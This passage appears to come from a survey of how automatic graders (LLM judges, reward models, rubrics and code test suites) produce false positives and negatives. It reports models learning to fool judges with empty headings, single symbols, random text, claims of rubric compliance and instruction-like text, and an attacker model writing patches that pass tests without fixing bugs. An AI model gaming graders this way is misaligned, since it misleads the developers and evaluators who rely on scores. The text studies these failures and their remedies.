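The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The first term is the general advantage of model m over baseline b. In the second term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length influences the judge for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so lengthening an already very long answer has little further effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γₓ, which may affect the two models differently.

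To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, set Δ to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions. For example, suppose a model has θₘ − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76. If we ignore the difficulty term, the sum is 0.36 and the win probability is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the probability falls to 40%, so the model no longer beats the baseline.

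The adjustment narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

But the method assumes that, once the regression controls for the model and the difficulty of the instruction, anything else associated with length is irrelevant to quality. If a model writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute, φ absorbs part of that real advantage and the adjustment removes it. The method also assumes that length has the same effect on every instruction, although a longer legal explanation and a longer haiku are hardly comparable.

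Dubois and colleagues showed how the first assumption can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a program that gave the same content-free text in reply to every instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified model had 57.5%. The raw win rate was 76.9%. The length adjustment made the result worse because it compensated the text for being short, although being short had not lowered its win rate. Constant texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The successful text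 made the judge misidentify which parts of its prompt were the answers to be compared, and removing a length term from the results cannot correct that. The judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, so the 86.5% does not show how often the same text would succeed with current judges.

### Style and rewording in reward models

A reward model is a language model that developers train on human preferences, usually to give each answer a single score. They use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. Because a reward model learns from preferences, it can also learn that people often preferred the longer answer.

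*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how far style can outweigh correctness. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a right and a wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with markdown. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, both answers have the same style in "normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in "hard" ones. The model with the best average was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. On hard mathematics comparisons, it was right in 28.4%. A preference for elaborate answers is common but not inevitable. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the top twenty models, was right in 57.5% of easy comparisons and 69.4% of hard ones.

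The concise and detailed versions differ in content as well as length, because GPT-4o wrote the concise ones by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary can drop the detail that made an answer right or wrong. In the chat category, the concise versions average 40 tokens (word fragments), while the detailed ones average 351 or more. Content changes less in the comparison between plain text and markdown, because GPT-4o only had to remove the formatting. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the same three accuracies.

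In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the wording instead. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and retested ten of its top models. Most of the transformations change both answers in the same way, for example by paraphrasing them, adding spaces around punctuation or adding typos, so the ranking of the two answers should stay the same.

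In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right answer is always in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always follows a markdown heading, so a model could score well just by favoring boxed answers. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied only on the box would have scored zero, so the models were evidently also responding to the mathematics.

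### Answers that are cut off, and answers that get lost

Length can also make a grader reject correct work. A model may reach its token limit, the cap on how much it can write, before it states its final answer, which leaves a judge with no answer to compare with the reference. If a model would solve 80 of 100 problems but the limit cuts off 15 of those solutions, it scores 65%. Those 15 are false negatives if the score is meant to measure what the model can solve, but not if finishing within the limit is part of the task. In both cases it makes sense to count cut-off replies separately, as with crashes, because a rerun with a higher limit shows how many would have been correct.

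A judge may also miss the final answer in a long solution. The solution can contain intermediate results, a correction halfway through and a remark after the conclusion, and the judge might mistakenly compare any of these with the reference. A test for this can keep the final answer fixed, vary the amount of correct working around it and count the rejections that occur only in the long version. Requiring the answer in a fixed place makes it easier to find, but risks rejecting correct answers, as happened on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

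### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for order effects is to run the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik tried this on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbot answers and could call a tie, the judges' agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

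Much of that loss comes from the tie rule. If a judge's verdict flips with the order on 20 of 100 pairs that have a definite winner, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single reading gets about 10 of the 20 right, while calling them all ties gets none right. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders avoids this loss. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with typed decision models, it removed the order effect by construction and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, at twice the price.

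Rubrics helped little in Soumik's experiments. Making the judge score five criteria before its verdict changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points on MT-Bench. On LLMBar, agreement changed by at most two points for four judges and fell by eight for Llama. Asking for step-by-step analysis worked better. It lowered no judge's agreement on either benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar. It also reduced the markdown bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the bias remained. No method reduced the preference for length for every judge. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, which seems sensible, but none of the nine methods compared does this.

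Developers who train their own reward model can address the bias during training. Wu and colleagues added a penalty whenever the model gave different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model's results on the original and transformed versions of RewardBench with those of a model trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | With penalty, original | With penalty, transformed |
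|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, and it helped with transformations not used in training. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In three categories, the penalty raised accuracy on transformed inputs by 3 to 4 points. In the safety category, it lowered accuracy on both versions, and the drop was smaller only because accuracy on the original questions fell further. Simply adding paraphrases to the training data helped less. In Chat Hard, it raised accuracy on transformed inputs from 54.1% to 54.6% and lowered accuracy on the original questions by 3 points.

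## Model judges under adversarial inputs

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges accept replies that contain no answer, even when they have the reference answer to compare them with. They discovered this when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the 7B model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its replies were the same two-word heading with no solution below it, and the judge accepted about 90% of the replies.

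### Ten inputs that answer nothing

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such inputs on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six, in four languages, were headings or opening phrases that normally come before a solution. The researchers submitted each input as the answer to every question in five test sets: GSM8K, MATH, 933 AIME problems, and two general question sets, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. None of the inputs answers any of the questions, so the share that a judge accepts is its false-positive rate. The prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

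The table gives each judge's average rate over the ten inputs, and its highest rate for any one input on any one test set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
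| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |

The paper's abstract gives rates "as high as 80%", but the detailed results reach 95%. The rates also depend heavily on the input. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to compare answers with references, accepted one of the headings for 87% of the AIME problems and a comma for 0.1%, so tests that used only commas would have made it look safe.

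### Why would a judge accept an empty reply?

Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge model solves the question and then compares its own answer, not the submitted one, with the reference. They occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, empty replies should pass most often on questions the judge can solve.

Their results allow a rough check of this. In one experiment, four judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and the majority of five verdicts decided. These are the average shares of empty replies that passed:

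| Judge, with reasoning and voting | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

For all four judges, the rate falls as the problems get harder, as the explanation predicts. Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case. On GSM8K, it accepted 13% of the empty replies when it had to reply with one word and 88% when it had room to work out the answer. Taking a majority vote over five judgments from the same judge doesn't help much, because it tends to make the same mistake each time.

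The explanation works less well for one-word verdicts. Llama 3 70B accepted 89% of the empty replies on AIME, and it is very unlikely to have solved that many competition problems without writing out any steps. Perhaps it only judged whether the reference looked like a plausible answer.

The judge's errors may depend on seeing the question, so Zhao and colleagues tried leaving it out. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must be going wrong there. They recommend omitting the question when grading mathematics, but not in general, because the judge may need it to recognise a correct answer. For example, if the reference is "B" and the reply gives the text of option B, a judge without the question can't tell that they match.

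### More accurate judges that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based checkers with model judges, both on a fixed set of answers and as sources of training rewards. The fixed set had 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (1 − FNR).

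Three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on every dataset when grading answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Average recall was 93% for Math-Verify, 92% for a checker from the Qwen team, and 86% for a simpler one that mostly matches strings. The paper's introduction says that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers, but that figure is for the simplest of the three. Recall for all three was much lower, between 35% and 58%, on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of more general science questions.

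General-Verifier was the best model judge in the comparison, with recall of 96% to 98% and precision of at least 98% on the four mathematics datasets. These figures don't measure its robustness to adversarial answers, because none of the answers in the set were generated to fool it.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several graders. In each, Math-Verify graded first and a model judge rechecked the answers it rejected, as in Xu and colleagues' method. The table shows each judge's precision and recall on the rejected answers, the share of adversarial inputs it accepted in a separate test, and the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point in training.

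| Judge for the recheck | Precision | Recall | Adversarial inputs accepted | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | 55.6 |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | not given |

Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 steps of training a model against it, the rewards it gave rose sharply. The rewards GPT-4o would have given the same replies did not rise, and they fell steeply towards the end. The model in training had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the submission was a single symbol, but the judge's reasoning described the submission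 as a set containing 0.3, so the judge had copied the reference into the submission and then found that the two matched. A model in training also exploited the judge of Gaia2, a benchmark of agent tasks.

The same judge also led to lower scores than Math-Verify alone on other data. On Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics dataset, the model scored 55.5 with the fine-tuned judge and 58.7 with Math-Verify alone. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, fell from 36.4 to 35.9 with the fine-tuned judge and rose to 41.4 with Math-Verify alone.

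A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how well it would hold up in training. A judge can still be both accurate and robust, since xVerify-3B was among the most accurate judges and one of the hardest to fool.

### What the probe of adversarial patterns predicts

The adversarial inputs in the table came from 13 classes, including empty symbols, random text, claims that the answer is correct, and text posing as instructions to the judge. Huang and colleagues tried each class on 471 problems. Models specialised for mathematics were consistently easier to fool than general ones of the same size. At 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math accepted 23.7%, 22.8% and 12.0% of the inputs, while the general Qwen2.5 models accepted 6.2%, 3.7% and 1.2%.

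A probe like this can find weaknesses, but it didn't reliably predict which training runs would fail. The model learned to exploit random text only against the fine-tuned judge, even though that judge accepted 10.6% of the random text and the original DeepSeek judge accepted 20.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their model was too weak to find the original judge's faults. The result may also be partly due to chance, because they seem to have run each configuration once per dataset.

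xVerify-3B held up in training as well as in the probe. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every reported checkpoint up to step 550, and the model was still improving on AIME problems. Huang and colleagues call it a discriminative judge because it gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and they recommend such judges partly because there is no reasoning for a submission to influence. That can't be the whole reason. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-72B also replied with a single word, and it accepted two thirds of the empty replies. xVerify's training on labelled verdicts probably matters at least as much.

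Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the inputs in Zhao and colleagues' test but only 0.4% of the empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' probe. Zhao and colleagues also found more false positives in Qwen2.5 judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters than in those with 7 and 14 billion, whereas Huang and colleagues found that larger judges were generally safer. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this disagreement. Huang and colleagues describe a prompt for judges without special training that leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, their false-positive rates on mathematics fell to similar levels. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to a judge used with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to test again.

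### Training a judge to reject empty openings

Zhao and colleagues' fix was to add replies with no substance to a judge's training data. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it as wrong. A typical example is a sentence stating that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RM.

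The 7-billion-parameter version of Master-RM accepted the ten adversarial inputs 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one input and test set. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted them 0.8% of the time on average and at most 5.4%. The training did not make the judges noticeably worse at grading real answers. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

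Most of this improvement came from ordinary judge training and a different prompt, rather than from the 20,000 added examples. Multi-sub RM, which has the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same training data without the additions, accepted only 1.1% of the inputs on average, while Qwen2.5-7B without judge training accepted 12.6%. The additions mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as Multi-sub RM's 11.5% acceptance rate for blank replies on NaturalReasoning. The labels for the original 160,000 answers came from Qwen2.5-72B. Even though it is one of the judges most easily fooled by empty replies, its verdicts on real answers were evidently good enough to train judges that mostly lack this weakness.

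The test was reasonably fair, but narrow. Zhao and colleagues made sure that none of the ten inputs appeared in the training data. A blank space or a Japanese heading looks little like an English sentence about donations, so Master-RM learned more than a list of phrases. But every test input, like every added example, is a reply with no answer in it, so the results don't show whether Master-RM would reject a confident wrong answer or a false claim that someone had already checked the solution. Zhao and colleagues suggest that others test text about reflection and self-checking at the end of a solution.

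New inputs of the same kind are easy to find. Phrases similar to the original ones fooled GPT-4o on up to 50% of GSM8K problems. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used an automatic search to find short inputs that together produced false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The judges were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

The people who built Master-RM measured its near-zero rates themselves, so an independent test would be more useful than a more precise figure. Tests of newer judges would also be useful. The newest commercial judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiments is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and Lukassen and colleagues tested their 2026 judges with padding and changes of tone, but not with empty replies. The rates in the first table are therefore poor estimates for current models, which could be much better or could still fail with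 some prompts.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so in principle it can reject bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three open models of this kind for mathematics, two from Skywork (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one from Qwen (7 billion). For the Skywork models, a solution's overall score is that of its last step, which estimates the chance of success. For the Qwen model, it is the lowest step score, because the model's task is to find the first error.

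Rewording or padding a solution rarely changed the score of either 7-billion-parameter model by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that should have mattered had less consistent effects. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed. Qwen's result is partly defensible, since every step of a solution may be valid even if it solves a different problem. Its response to false assumptions inside the reasoning is harder to defend, because some scores fell by a full point while many others stayed almost the same.

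Tiwari and colleagues then used an optimiser with full access to each model to find text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. The small Skywork model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same text also worked on problems from a different year. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. Qwen gave flawed solutions an average score of 0.66 even without an attack, and the attack lowered it to 0.44. In this test, only the smallest of the three models fits the abstract's description of such models as "systematically exploitable".

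Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with the graders' scores as the only reward. Its rewards rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%, so nearly all the solutions with high scores must have been wrong. The low accuracy doesn't mean that training damaged the model, because a model that small solves few AIME problems anyway. They attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. Training on Skywork's scores led to elaborate, flawed reasoning, while training on Qwen's led to replies that said too little to contain a mistake. Qwen's scoring rule may have caused this, because when the lowest-scoring step decides the score for the whole solution, a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose points.

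Reward models that give a whole answer one score have similar problems. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one written to exploit the grader. The models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs.

### Rubrics

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single reference answer. For each of these, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A model judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This splits one vague judgement into several specific ones, but the judge can still get each one wrong.

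Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how these errors grow in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and had three other judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the same replies against them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

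| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of these wrong credits are random mistakes by the judge rather than exploitation. Each new mistake counts as a new credit even if the model has learned nothing, which may be why the shares were already so high at the first measurement. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of exploitation, and so are the results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored highest there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

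The 53,447 mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, a criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the reply only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria could prevent some of the errors in the first group, whichever judge is used.

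Mahmoud and colleagues also checked candidate judges on ordinary replies from the untrained model. GPT-5 wrongly credited about 4% of the criteria, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% in medicine and 20% in science. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of all criteria, since they add up to 100% with the false negatives and the agreements. The actual false-positive rates must be higher. The check suggests that newer judges make fewer mistakes on ordinary replies, but GPT-5 was not used as a judge in training.

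A model can also learn to tell the judge that it has met the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly made such claims even when the derivation or explanation the question asked for was missing. By step 600, all eight of its replies received full rubric credit on 41.2% of the prompts. Because those eight replies score the same, the rubric provides no basis in training for preferring one over another, so it can't correct the missing explanations.

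Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge and look for the point where its rewards diverge from the true rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues look for that point without using another judge. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same replies without it. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in true reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

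Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward worse replies if the rubric left something out. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for things a reply should contain, so adding material usually raised the score, and a stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor could earn the credit for safety. A stronger judge can't fix faulty criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step.

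## Test suites as graders of code

A test suite runs the submitted program instead of reading it, so a longer explanation or a confident tone can't change the verdict. But a wrong program can pass if the tests use too few inputs, and a correct one can fail if they require details missing from the task description.

### One function, two faults

Suppose a task asks for a function that removes repeated items from a list but doesn't specify the order of the result. The reference solution returns the items in the order they first appear. The benchmark's author runs this solution on [1, 1, 2] and [3, 3, 1] and uses the outputs as the expected results.

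Two models submit programs. One program compares each item only with the item just before it, and the other removes every repeat and then sorts what is left.

| Input | Reference | Compares neighbours only | Removes repeats and sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] (test) | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| [3, 3, 1] (test) | [3, 1] | [3, 1] | [1, 3] |
| [1, 2, 1] (no test) | [1, 2] | [1, 2, 1] | [1, 2] |

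The suite gives a false positive for the program that compares neighbours, which passes both tests but wrongly leaves [1, 2, 1] unchanged. It also gives a false negative for the sorting program, which meets every requirement of the task but fails one of the tests.

Adding the last row as a test would catch the wrong program. But if the author added [2, 1, 2] instead, the expected result would be [2, 1], and the sorting program would fail that test too. More tests can therefore increase the number of false negatives. To accept the sorting program, the author has to ignore order when comparing results. Alternatively, the task could state the required order, which would make sorting incorrect.

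SWE-bench applies the same method to whole repositories. The tests for each bug report come from the change the project's maintainers made to fix the bug. That change is the reference patch, which many papers call the gold patch. The maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, such tests are often overly specific and can therefore reject correct fixes.

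### Generating more tests

EvalPlus (2023) extends HumanEval and MBPP by mutating test inputs, for example by removing or repeating a list item. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that this raises the average number of tests per MBPP task from 3.1 to 105.4.

A program that fails the extra tests may still be correct, as the MBPP case in Gupta and Joshi's survey showed. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that a small model had written during training and that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed 48% of them as wrong. For two other models, the shares were 45% and 63%. Some of EvalPlus's own tests and reference solutions are faulty, as its users have reported.

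Generating tests is harder in a repository because the generator has to work out where a test belongs and what it must import. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the likely files, then functions, then lines, and write tests there. They ran these tests on the reference patches and on patches that coding agents had submitted to two SWE-bench leaderboards. When a submitted patch and the reference gave different results, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak.

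One task, from the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had missing values.

| Result | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
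|---|---|---|
| Tasks with weak tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches among the passes on those tasks | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
| Wrong passes found by repairing the log parser | 64 | 79 |
| All wrong passes, each counted once | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The log parser, which extracts test results from the text output, sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test. On SWE-bench Verified, fixing the parser exposed nearly as many wrong passes as the new tests did, so better tests alone would have exposed only about half of them.

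Small changes in score were enough to change the rankings because many agents had nearly equal scores. The ten highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified lost between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points each. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to the same 53.6%.

The method can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the reference. It still found 26 tasks with weak tests in a set that 93 professional developers had helped to select. This is probably due more to the difficulty of spotting weak tests than to the developers' ability, since a reader can see a strange requirement in a test but has to think of the inputs that the test leaves out.

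### Comparing a patch with the reference patch

Differential execution runs the submitted patch and the reference patch on the same inputs and compares their behavior. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 331 of one agent's patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A language model predicted that 109 of them would behave differently from the reference and proposed inputs to expose the difference. Running the code confirmed a difference in 94 patches, or 28.4% of the 331.

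A program can behave differently from its reference and still be correct, as the sorting program in the example does on many lists, so that result doesn't mean that 28.4% of the patches were wrong. A reference patch is one way to satisfy a bug report, but it may also include changes that weren't requested, and it can itself be wrong. Kachroo and colleagues likewise say that a difference found by running two patches proves they aren't equivalent, but doesn't prove that the submitted one fails to satisfy the bug report.

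Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how large this gap can be by examining 873 patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. All 873 had passed their tests, but their text differed from the reference.

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
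| Behaves differently on an input that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A model reviewer judged the fix to be wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

Treating every difference as an error would have overstated the number of wrong fixes almost ninefold, and counting only differences on inputs from the bug report would still have overstated it nearly threefold. The reviewer judged 91 of the 169 differences harmless, often because they concerned ordering, formatting or random draws, and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the submitted patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

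The last row is the least certain, because no person labelled any of these patches. A second model, which didn't see the first model's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first had judged wrong and judged 32 others wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

Audits that use different rules can differ much more than this. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models. He found that 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but only 12 (0.9%) were still judged wrong after three rounds of model review. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. TestJack covered different models and attempts, and Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound. But because 43.5% is so close to Rajan's 40%, the rule for confirming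 an error may explain most of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5%. A person could probably resolve much of the disagreement by reading a random sample of the 542 patches.

### Deliberately wrong patches

These audits examined patches from agents that were mostly trying to solve the task. Rajan also tested on how many tasks an attacker could pass the tests without solving the task. The attacker, a Claude model, saw the bug report, the tests that a fix should make pass, and usually the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan counted a task if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference patch. Many of these patches handled only the exact names or values in the tests.

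The table gives the share of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that accepted such a patch. The rows for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Differs on any input | Differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so a rate like this measures the attacker as much as the test suite. It is also a share of tasks, like the attack figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey, rather than a false-positive rate.

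The first version of Rajan's audit gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4, or 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of the 14, the only patches that passed were the real fix. An attacker can easily produce a short fix by accident, because correcting the bug may be the simplest way to pass. When the real fix was hidden, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches matched it, although the model may also have remembered some of the fixes from its training data. Zhang still cites a range of 25% to 28.5% from the audit's first version, and the 28.5% in Gupta and Joshi's survey probably refers to the same 14 tasks.

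The lower end of that range came from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. An attacker's patch passed the tests on 4 of the 16 usable tasks, but on two of those the passing patches appear to behave the same as the reference solution, so the current result is 2 to 4 tasks out of 16. Neither sample is representative. The 49 SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, and 16 tasks are too few for a useful percentage.

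There is some evidence that weak tests also raise the scores of ordinary agents. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, agents' pass rates were 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Part of this gap may arise because every exploitable task is possible to pass, while some of the other tasks may not be. The evidence was much weaker when Rajan compared exploitable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass (p = 0.09 for one run and 0.014 for three runs combined).

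### Tests that reject correct patches

To prove a false negative, someone has to find a correct patch that fails the tests. Agents supply many candidates, since any failed attempt might be correct. But a person has to read the attempt, the tests and the bug report to decide whether the attempt is correct.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

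In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced one particular implementation. For example, in a bug report for the Python tool pylint, a user asks for it to read type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the user never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a function of another name fails at the import, before any test runs.

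In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked behaviour outside the task description. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the maintainers had fixed three bugs in one change. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems. OpenAI says in its summary that all 59.4% have tests that reject correct patches, which goes slightly further than this breakdown supports.

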